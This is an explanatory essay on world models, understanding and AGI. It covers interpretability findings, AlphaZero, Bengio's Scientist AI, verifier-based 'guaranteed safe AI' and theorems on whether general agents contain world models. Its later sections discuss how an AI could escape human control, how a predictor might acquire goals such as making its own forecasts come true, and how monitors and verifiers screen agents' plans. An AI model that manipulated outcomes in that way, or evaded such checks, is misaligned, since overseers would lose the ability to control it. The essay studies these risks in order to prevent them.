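x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13 there are three such triples (x, y, z): (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a complicated rule that pairs up the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples must be odd. Swapping y and z is a simpler way to pair them. Because the number is odd, this must also leave at least one triple without a partner, and in that triple y and z must be equal. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

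Someone can check all this without seeing why anyone would start from those triples. Gupta and Pruthi say that a world model of a proof likewise tracks which statements follow from which, but can't pick out the key step, explain why a step was natural or outline the strategy. The distinction is real, because a computer check can show that an AI's proof is correct without showing whether the AI could explain the idea behind it.

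However, the case works only against a world model on its own. LeCun's planner uses its world model to search for actions that lead to a goal, and a system that searches for proofs similarly has to choose steps for what they might lead to. Choosing steps this way is at least part of what Poincaré thought was missing. A planner might know why it took a step and still be unable to give an outline that helps anyone else, so his standard isn't fully met. But Gupta and Pruthi mostly compare understanding with a checker, when they should compare it with an agent that uses a world model.

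Their third case comes from Karl Popper. In Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and an atom gives off light when an electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. In hydrogen, a drop from the third orbit to the second always produces red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. A simulation of the orbits could calculate every line in hydrogen's spectrum. But Bohr introduced his rule about orbits to explain why atoms emit light in sharp lines and not in a continuous band. Popper held that a person who doesn't know this fails to understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

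This is the least convincing of the cases, because it changes what the system is supposed to understand. Understanding Bohr's theory as a piece of science requires knowing what problem he faced, but understanding hydrogen doesn't obviously require it. Textbooks also describe this history at length, so a language model that had never simulated an atom could explain Bohr's problem. Popper's test is therefore easier for a system that describes than for one that simulates. Whether a system that predicts well also finds the underlying law, as Newton did for Kepler's orbits, is a separate question for experiments.

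### Whether "is prime" can belong to the model

The obvious reply to the domino case is to add abstract states to the world model. Along with the position of each domino, it could record that 641 is prime and link this to which rows fall. Gupta and Pruthi, who expected this reply, object that if the states can contain any abstraction, a defender can explain away every failure by adding another abstraction, and nothing could refute the claim that understanding is a matter of having a world model. They also call the reply circular, because it puts the understanding into the states and then credits the world model with it.

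The first objection is fair against somebody who adds "is prime" only after hearing about the dominoes, but not against models built at several levels from the start, because an abstract level can make risky predictions of its own. Of the 999 possible inputs from 2 to 1,000, 168 are prime. A model that links primes to dominoes predicts that the divisor stretch will stay up for those 168 and fall for the other 831. If the machine is working properly, one wrong prediction refutes the model.

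Such models are also ordinary. De Regt and colleagues note that engineers often study regularities at levels above basic physics and leave out friction or chemical decay, because the extra detail wouldn't reveal the patterns they need. Gupta and Pruthi follow the usual practice in AI research when they choose dominoes as the states, but their definition of a world model doesn't require that choice.

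The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss. If a programmer writes "is prime" into the model, the insight was the programmer's, but a system deserves credit if it works out for itself, from watching dominoes, that one property of the input explains which rows fall. A system whose world model has several levels also has to choose the right one, citing the prime number when someone asks about a working machine and the glue when someone asks about a broken one. That choice takes skill beyond having the model, so Gupta and Pruthi are right that understanding takes more than a world model, but they haven't shown that it needs something of a completely different kind.

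### Understanding as something a system can do

Some philosophers would call that skill the whole of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin, de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld connect understanding with abilities. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* proposes a purely behavioural definition of language understanding, under which a system understands if it appears to do so to an average questioner in an unrestricted conversation.

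The standard objection is Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour would be perfect, but hardly anyone would say it understood a word. Tests on new cases help, because the table has no entry for a case its builders left out. But a questioner can't be sure which cases are new to a system trained on most of the internet, so examining the system's internal workings is also useful.

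*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts discoveries about the insides of networks into three grades of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a network connects many appearances of the same thing. For example, Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.

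The middle grade is understanding the state of the world, including how it changes. The main example is a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network produced moves that were legal only in the new position.

The highest grade is principled understanding, in which a network replaces many memorised facts with the rule behind them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

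The researchers found that the network represented each number as a rotation. One step on a 113-hour clock is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 steps and then 71 more make about 401 degrees, or one full turn plus 41 degrees, which is where 13 lies. The network did this on five circles at different speeds, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that this mechanism had formed before the jump in accuracy. The jump came as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

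This is the best available answer to the charge of circularity, because nobody gave the network the rule. The claim that it uses the rule would also have been easy to refute if it were false, because switching off the mechanism would have had no effect. Whether the network understands addition depends on what counts as understanding. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding as the compression of information. The network does very well by that standard, because it reduced 12,769 possible sums to one procedure. It does worse by Grimm's standard. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can say what would change on a clock with 114 hours, but this network's rotations are fixed at 113, and it has no input for the size of the clock.

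Large language models are messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some principled and some crude. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they produce 95. The crude mechanisms sometimes override the principled ones. One study found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content could interfere with it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with silly premises, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

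People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them and looking for a simpler explanation. So a correct answer from a language model doesn't show whether the model used a principle or a set of shortcuts. Some evidence suggests that the two can be separated. When researchers removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, it became much worse at reciting text and recalling facts but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

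A graded account like this is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it identifies what to look for and where. Its weakness is that a system could reach the highest grade without being able to explain what it does or choose the right level for a question, since the three grades measure only how much a mechanism unifies. Gupta and Pruthi's cases highlight both of these abilities.

### Putting understanding first inside the world model

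*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats understanding as the main job of a world model. Most current systems predict what will happen next, but the Shanghai researchers want a world model that also works out what is happening now and why. A model of a factory machine, for example, would recognise which mode the machine is running in, where normal behaviour ends and how the machine got into its present state. They argue that this matters because the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.

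They also point out that a video generator may produce realistic futures and still be useless for controlling a robot, because it loses track of hidden objects or of what an action changes. They conclude that understanding should come first, with prediction used mainly to test and refine it. This is a judgement from a perspective article, which includes no experiment comparing the two priorities.

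They use "understanding" in a fairly modest sense, to mean a grasp of a system's hidden state, its causal structure and the uncertainties that matter for acting on it. This is close to Grimm's account and has little to do with Popper's. A model could meet their standard without being able to explain why Bohr needed his orbits. Such understanding would also be hard to measure without predictions of some kind, so a laboratory that followed their advice would still score its models on predictions, though mainly those about interventions and faults.

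## The view that a complete world model would still not be AGI

Danijar Hafner thinks a world model that never made a wrong prediction would nearly amount to AGI, while LeCun thinks other parts would still be missing. The best argument for LeCun's view is that someone can know exactly how a thing works and still have little idea what to do with it.

### The rules of Go and how to play it

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points to surround territory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the game's nine rules fit on one page of code. Those rules are an exact transition function, because they give the next position for any position and move. They also specify who has won, so in principle they determine the best move in every position.

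In a small game, a program that has only the rules can find the best move by brute force. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, so the program can follow every line of play to the end. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and a player typically has a choice of about 250 moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, examined about 16,000 Go positions a second. At that speed, checking every sequence of moves would take far too long.

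| Moves ahead | Sequences to check | Time at 16,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62,500 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 3.9 billion | 2.8 days |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 480 years |

A game often lasts around 200 moves, so AlphaZero had to learn which few sequences were worth checking. It started with the rules and played millions of games against itself. It used these games to train a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The probabilities steer the search towards promising moves, and the estimate lets AlphaZero judge a position without playing to the end. If the network narrows 250 possible moves to three at each turn, looking six moves ahead means checking 729 sequences, which takes less than a twentieth of a second.

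AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them, at first from records of human games and later from self-play.

Bengio and colleagues think this pattern is common, and that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. They hope a machine could learn a compact world model from fairly little data and then use it to generate unlimited practice data. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because DeepMind could program in the rules. MuZero later learned its own model and played just as well, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods have generally been less successful when the model had to be learned.

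### What else would be missing

A transition function predicts outcomes but doesn't rank them. A model of a kitchen predicts both which actions would cook dinner and which would burn the house down. The rules of Go include scoring, but a parent who wants a child to win narrowly uses the same rules to choose very different moves from a player who is trying to win. The goal has to come from somewhere else, such as the cost module in LeCun's design.

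Planning takes at least as much computation outside games. A perfect traffic simulator could predict the effect of any setting of a city's traffic lights. With 100 junctions and four settings for each, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations, so the city would still need a good way to choose which to simulate.

A system with a perfect transition function would still have to explore, because it might not know what state the world is in. Suppose a doctor has a flawless model of two diseases, and a patient is equally likely to have either. A blood test comes back positive for 90% of people with one disease and 10% of people with the other. On average, it removes 0.53 bits of the doctor's one bit of uncertainty. A scan that comes back positive for 90% of people with either disease removes none. The model provides these percentages, but the doctor still has to compare the tests and decide whether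 the blood test is worth its cost and risk.

A correct theory can still have concepts that are impractical to use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, whose equations work for small systems but require too much computation for large ones. Chemists therefore use more approximate theories with their own concepts, and biologists use still others. A machine that knew physics perfectly but could not form a concept like "cell" could predict very little about a patient in the time available. No search method guarantees finding the right concept, either. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter.

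With unlimited computing power, most of these gaps would close. The system could try every plan, compare every test, and calculate everything from the physics. It would lack only a goal. No real machine has unlimited computing power, so in practice even a complete world model with no errors looks insufficient for AGI.

### A system that predicts without goals

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build AI without goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict, leaving people to decide what to do with its answers.

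The design has two parts. One is a world model that generates theories about causes and effects and gives more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival gets equal weight only if it makes the data 1,024 times as likely. The other part is an "inference machine", a neural network that takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. In Go, the rules would correspond to the world model and AlphaZero's network to the inference machine.

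Averaging over theories makes the system cautious. Suppose three theories about a new drug have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of serious harm under each is 1%, 2% and 90%. A system that uses only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 1%. The weighted average is 0.6% + 0.6% + 9%, or about 10%, which might be enough to stop the trial.

Bengio and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, ways of affecting the world and goals of its own. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, limits the output to probabilities and tries to remove the goals. It would train on fixed data, with a single correct probability for each question, and keep no memory from one question to the next. Language models, by contrast, learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then get further training that rewards answers people like.

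*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a way of labelling the data, under which most text would enter training as something that somebody said. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of someone writing that the Earth is flat. The system learns that the person wrote this, and has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat, since that is one possible explanation for why they wrote it. People could then ask the system what is true, and not just what someone would say.

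The 2026 paper also proves a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training error. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Suppose a harmful plan would succeed only if the predictor missed 40 separate warnings, and a random predictor misses each one half the time, independently. Then about one random predictor in a trillion would miss them all. If C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most about one in a billion.

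The inequality is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues argue that they are without measuring them in a working system. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so in their view nothing pushes training towards the dangerous ones. But errors in a neural network are rarely independent, and a single mistaken assumption could make it miss all 40 warnings at once. The paper also lists what the labelling step must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it.

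### Turning a predictor into an agent

Turning a strong predictor into an agent takes very little. In Go, a short program could use the predictor to estimate the probability of winning after each legal move, then play the move with the highest probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. Raymond D, a commenter on the proposal, makes the same point with a program that classifies chess moves by quality. The program becomes an agent once somebody uses its classifications to choose moves, even though the program itself has not changed.

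The short program works because the predictor has already estimated the probability of winning, which is the difficult task. The program would be useless with only the rules of Go, which don't give that probability. A Scientist AI with a good inference machine would therefore have much more than a world model, and would be that much closer to being an agent.

Bengio has come to treat this as an advantage. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants to build a predictor to screen the actions of other AI systems, then build an agent from it. The agent would choose actions by estimating how likely each is to achieve the user's goal safely. The same network would do the safety check, and its designers would train it not to exploit cases where the check is uncertain. The proof in the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, so they need a separate safety argument.

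A predictor might also acquire goals during training. If its designers rewarded it for long-run accuracy, it could score better by making the world more predictable, for instance by issuing an election forecast that brings about its own result. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training on data that the system's answers can't affect. They also suggest asking for predictions on the assumption that nobody will see them. This removes the most obvious incentive, but a network could still develop a goal by accident, so the argument that it won't still depends on C and R.

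*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also warns that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. A second copy of the system could check the answer for danger, as Bengio's team proposes. The same post argues that a system that can't act will fall behind ones that can, because seeking out information is the best way to do science. The proposal partly answers this, because the system could calculate which experiment would be most informative, as with the blood test above, and leave people to run it. That seems workable for a clinical trial but much too slow for a robot learning to handle unfamiliar objects.

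Researchers also disagree about whether agency can be separated from general ability. Mitrokhov (2024), in *Between world models and model worlds*, starts from the premise that agency gives an artificial system its capacity to generalise. LawZero holds that understanding of any depth "can be disentangled from preference". Ha and Schmidhuber's system is modest evidence for LawZero's view, because they trained its world model before the controller that chose its actions. But the world model learned from recordings of an agent acting in the games, so the separation wasn't complete.

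### A separate world model as a safety check

Other researchers expect companies to build powerful agents anyway and want to check the agents' plans against a world model that the agents don't control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs. Each has a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

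Suppose a robot has to push a glass that stands 10 cm from the edge of a table. The world model allows for the glass sliding up to 10% further than intended, and the specification requires the glass to stay at least 2 cm from the edge. A 7 cm push moves the glass 7.7 cm at most, which leaves 2.3 cm, so the verifier approves it. A 7.5 cm push could leave only 1.75 cm, so the verifier rejects it. If the table is wet and the model doesn't cover wet tables, the proof is still valid but the glass may fall. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can.

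*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, since errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan. Writing the specification is hard too. Bengio co-wrote the 2024 proposal, but he told 80,000 Hours that a formula for "harm" is essentially impossible in matters involving people and society. His own approach describes harm in ordinary language and rejects an action if some plausible reading makes it dangerous.

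The British research agency ARIA is funding the best-known attempt, a £59 million programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general ones were acquiring the same skills sooner than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had moved to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also judged it less likely that countries would agree in time to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

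ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. The change also makes the world model much easier to build, because engineers can specify how a firewall should handle each packet of data almost as exactly as the rules of Go. Nobody can do that for a hospital. The programme may well produce useful tools, but success with firewalls would be little evidence of whether anyone can verify an AI that acts among people.

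### General or universal intelligence

Researchers disagree even about what "general" means. In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and Hassabis replied online that he was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that people only seem general to themselves. He said they are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

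Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. Suppose a learner sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next digit. If every continuation is equally likely, either guess is right half the time and no way of learning beats any other. A learner can do better only if it has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour certain kinds of pattern, and the world contains patterns of that kind. So no system can be good at learning everything, as universal intelligence would require. A system that is general in Hassabis's sense could still, in theory, learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

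LeCun's chess example shows that people aren't the best at everything, which few people would deny. Hassabis's definition has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet. He supports it by comparing the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An ordinary laptop is also close to a Turing machine, and nobody considers it generally intelligent. The phrase "enough time" doesn't specify how much time is needed, which is most of what matters, as it is in Go.

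LeCun and Hassabis are closer on what to build. In a 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence". He listed its ingredients as learned world models, consistent memory, planning, reasoning and safety by design. Hassabis listed several of the same abilities among those that current systems lack.

### How a world model and AGI can come apart

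A working Scientist AI would have an excellent world model and no agency, so whether it counted as AGI would depend on the test. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it could earn many of the points for knowledge and reasoning just by answering questions. It would fail ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration, unless someone added software to act on its predictions. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggests that agency may be the largest remaining gap to human-level intelligence apart from control of a body.

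A system can also be competent without an explicit world model, as R2D2 was at Atari games. A single model-free system that could do the full range of human work would pass a test based purely on performance, even though nobody had built a world model for it.

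## Whether a general agent must contain a world model

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough long goals must encode a transition function. This suggests that a model-free system able to do the full range of human work might well contain a world model anyway. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works internally or how it learned. Its conditions matter because it is the best formal argument that world models are necessary for general intelligence.

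### What the theorem says

The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. It must also be able to get from any state to any other. The dinner-table example fails this last condition because a broken glass stays broken.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine, which takes a long series of exact steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

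For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a). For n greater than 1, the error is at most

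√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001.

Depth can make up for a lack of skill. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate. If it maintained that fraction to a depth of 1,681, its policy would still reveal the same probability to within 0.05.

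### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals and watching which option it picks. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number from the robot's choices alone. We give the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a green button and then getting at most k successes in ten attempts, or by pressing a red button and then getting more than k. It must use the same grip every time, so it can't fail on purpose.

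| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

As we raise k, an optimal agent switches from red to green at k = 7, which means the grip succeeds between about 64.5% and 74% of the time. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at k = 70, which narrows the range to about 69.4% to 70.4%. The robot has to press a button before it grips anything, so its policy must already contain this information about the grip's success rate.

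An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only slightly. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the worse button only if that button offers at least 90% of the better one's chance of success. The worse button offers 54% of that chance at k = 6 and 62% at k = 7, so this agent also has to switch at 7. With δ = 0.5, it could choose the worse button at either value, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. As the number of attempts grows, this leeway becomes a smaller share of the total, so greater depth compensates for the agent's mistakes.

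Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and gripping, and one for the outcome. The button adds one more, so a depth of 101 corresponds to 50 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal of that depth.

### Agents that seek immediate results

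Richens and colleagues also prove that the argument fails for agents that care only about the next state. Suppose a robot always chooses a firm grip over a gentle one when the goal is to be holding the object one step later. That choice is optimal if the firm grip works 90% of the time and the gentle one 40%, but also if both work 5% of the time or both always work. So even perfect choices don't narrow down the probability that the firm grip works.

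An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs only a ranking of its actions for each goal. With longer goals, it must weigh different numbers of successes and failures against each other, and a ranking isn't enough. This fits the earlier result by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues that a model has to become more faithful as it serves more policies and value functions. Their result is about models that an agent plans with, while this one also covers agents that weren't designed to plan.

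### An experiment with agents that broke the rules

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then tried to recover the transition function from the agents' choices.

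None of the agents met the theorem's condition. At every depth tested, each did as badly as possible on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked fairly well. For the agents with 10,000 steps of training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with a depth setting of 10 to 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 600. For those with only 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 at 10 to 0.155 at 600, because asking about longer goals can't recover what an agent never learned.

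This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, which would make the result much more relevant to real systems. However, Richens and colleagues built these agents with an explicit world model and had them plan with it. The procedure saw only the agents' choices, so this was a fair test of whether it can recover a model from behaviour, but not of whether model-free agents acquire one. The environment also had only 100 combinations of state and action.

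### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness weakens the guarantee. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons would have at least half the best possible chance of success on each of these goals, yet we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error could be as large as 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that doesn't randomise. With 500 attempts, the limits are 0.029 and 0.022.

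The extension to hidden states is much stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually get into position and use the right grip often enough, so wandering is an optimal way to carry out the plan. The agent needs knowledge only to decide which button to press at the start.

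The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might make the result false. The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a robot that has to work out what is behind a cupboard door and get dinner ready on time.

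Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise and can see the full state. A goal such as "at most 7 successes in 10, or more than 7" covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. In his version, the agent chooses between only two sequences, such as ten successes in a row or k failures in a row. If a grip works 70% of the time, ten successes in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures have a 9% chance and three have a 2.7% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from failures to successes at k = 3, which implies that the grip's success rate is between about 69.8% and 75.5%. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original theorem's general bound.

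### What an agent has to remember

The original theorem covers an agent in a single environment. A more general agent would face many, often without being told which one it was in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an agent's memory must contain.

Suppose two buildings have identical corridors, but the up and down lift buttons are swapped in one of them. An agent in the lift sees the same things in both buildings but needs to take opposite actions. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must differ between the two buildings when it reaches the lift.

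They also give a lower limit on the difference. Suppose the agent always reaches the lift, pressing a wrong button loses 0.5 points, and the agent averages within 0.05 points of the best possible score. If later rewards aren't discounted, it can press the wrong button at most 10% of the time in each building. The typical contents of its memory in the two buildings must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

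The experiment used a small grid with a fork at the end of a corridor and a hidden setting that could swap up and down. Agents without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from always choosing one arm, because they often failed to commit to either. Agents that remembered their last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and two kinds of agent with a recurrent network as memory succeeded 75% and 78% of the time.

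When the agents first reached the fork, a linear probe could not read the hidden setting from their memory, since nothing had yet revealed it. After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% for those without. The success rates are a less reliable guide to what memory does, because some of the failures came from training difficulties. Even a recurrent agent that was told the hidden setting succeeded only 78% of the time.

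In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of certain test goals, someone can decode the local transition probabilities from it. In the experiment, a decoder trained on the memory of one recurrent agent reduced the error in predicting the next state at the fork from 46% to 17%. But the value of each test goal is itself a prediction about the next state, so a memory that can estimate all of them accurately is already close to a world model by definition. This theorem therefore adds less support for the claim that a general agent must contain a world model than the theorem about telling environments apart.

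### The older good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a famous early argument that competence requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they claimed to show that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, or have the same structure. The proof shows much less than the title suggests, though people still cite the title as if it settled the matter.

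*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the theorem's setup as three random variables: a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an output that depends on both. The regulator succeeds by making the output as predictable as possible. A helmsman, for example, sees which way the current is pushing a boat and turns the wheel to hold a steady course. The theorem shows that the simplest successful helmsman always responds to the same current in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model of the system.

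The rule for setting the wheel according to the current doesn't predict what the current will do next, or where the boat would go if the helmsman turned the wrong way. The rule can even be constant. In a lock where the wheel has no effect, a helmsman who never touches it does as well as anyone, and his rule still counts as a model under the theorem. Richens and colleagues therefore object that a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a model.

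The word "every" in the title is also wrong. If two wheel positions worked equally well against some current, a helmsman could toss a coin to choose between them and do just as well, but the theorem excludes this helmsman as needlessly complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby proved only that some good regulators are models. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* calls the result fairly simple and worth knowing, but calls the original paper misleading and unclear about what it proves.

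Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that does cover every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if it and its environment never leave some set of acceptable situations once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with the agent's sensor readings.

This version is more general, but the model it guarantees may be trivial. An observer might attribute to a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C only a permanent belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and use it to explain why many simple robots and simulated creatures do their jobs with no apparent model. They also say that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, since somebody else might interpret the same agent differently. By contrast, the procedure of Richens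 and colleagues produces numbers that anyone can compare with the true probabilities.

### Encoding a model without using it

Richens and colleagues prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy. They say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent plans with the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. An enormous table like Blockhead's, listing the best action for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem. We could extract the transition function by looking up the right entries, even though nothing in the table makes predictions.

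So the table has an implicit world model only in the broadest sense, and it can't use that model. This limitation matters less for real machines, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no computer could store such a table. A real agent would have to work out its choices, and predicting outcomes is the obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to expect real agents to use their models, but it isn't part of the proof.

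### Rare events

The recovered model can also leave out rare events. Suppose the robot's grip crushes the object 1% of the time. In 50 attempts, there is a 60.5% chance that it never does. An optimal agent offered a choice between "no crushed objects" and "at least one" therefore picks the first, as it would if crushing were impossible, so the procedure estimates the probability of crushing as zero.

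Longer goals would reveal the danger, because at 69 attempts at least one crushed object becomes more likely than none, and the optimal agent changes its choice. If the accident happened once in a million attempts, the agent's choice would change only at about 693,000 attempts.

Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited goals can get by with a sparse model of the more common transitions, which is sensible for most purposes. But an agent could pass every test up to a great depth with a model that leaves out a particular accident, so the theorem offers little assurance of safety in surgery or nuclear power.

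### Whether real agents are competent enough

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct published criticism, arguing that the theorem requires a kind of competence that no realistic agent has. They prove that, for any fixed standard of success, an agent that is less than optimal, doesn't randomise and looks only at the current state will fail to meet that standard at some depth. For example, an agent with 99% of the best agent's chance of success at each sub-goal falls below half the best agent's overall success rate after 69 sub-goals.

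This undermines the idea that we can get an arbitrarily accurate model by asking about longer and longer goals, because the agent will stop being competent at some point. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is about an agent that meets the standard up to a particular depth. The experiment with agents that violated the theorem's assumptions partly answers the objection, since their average performance was good enough to recover a fairly accurate model.

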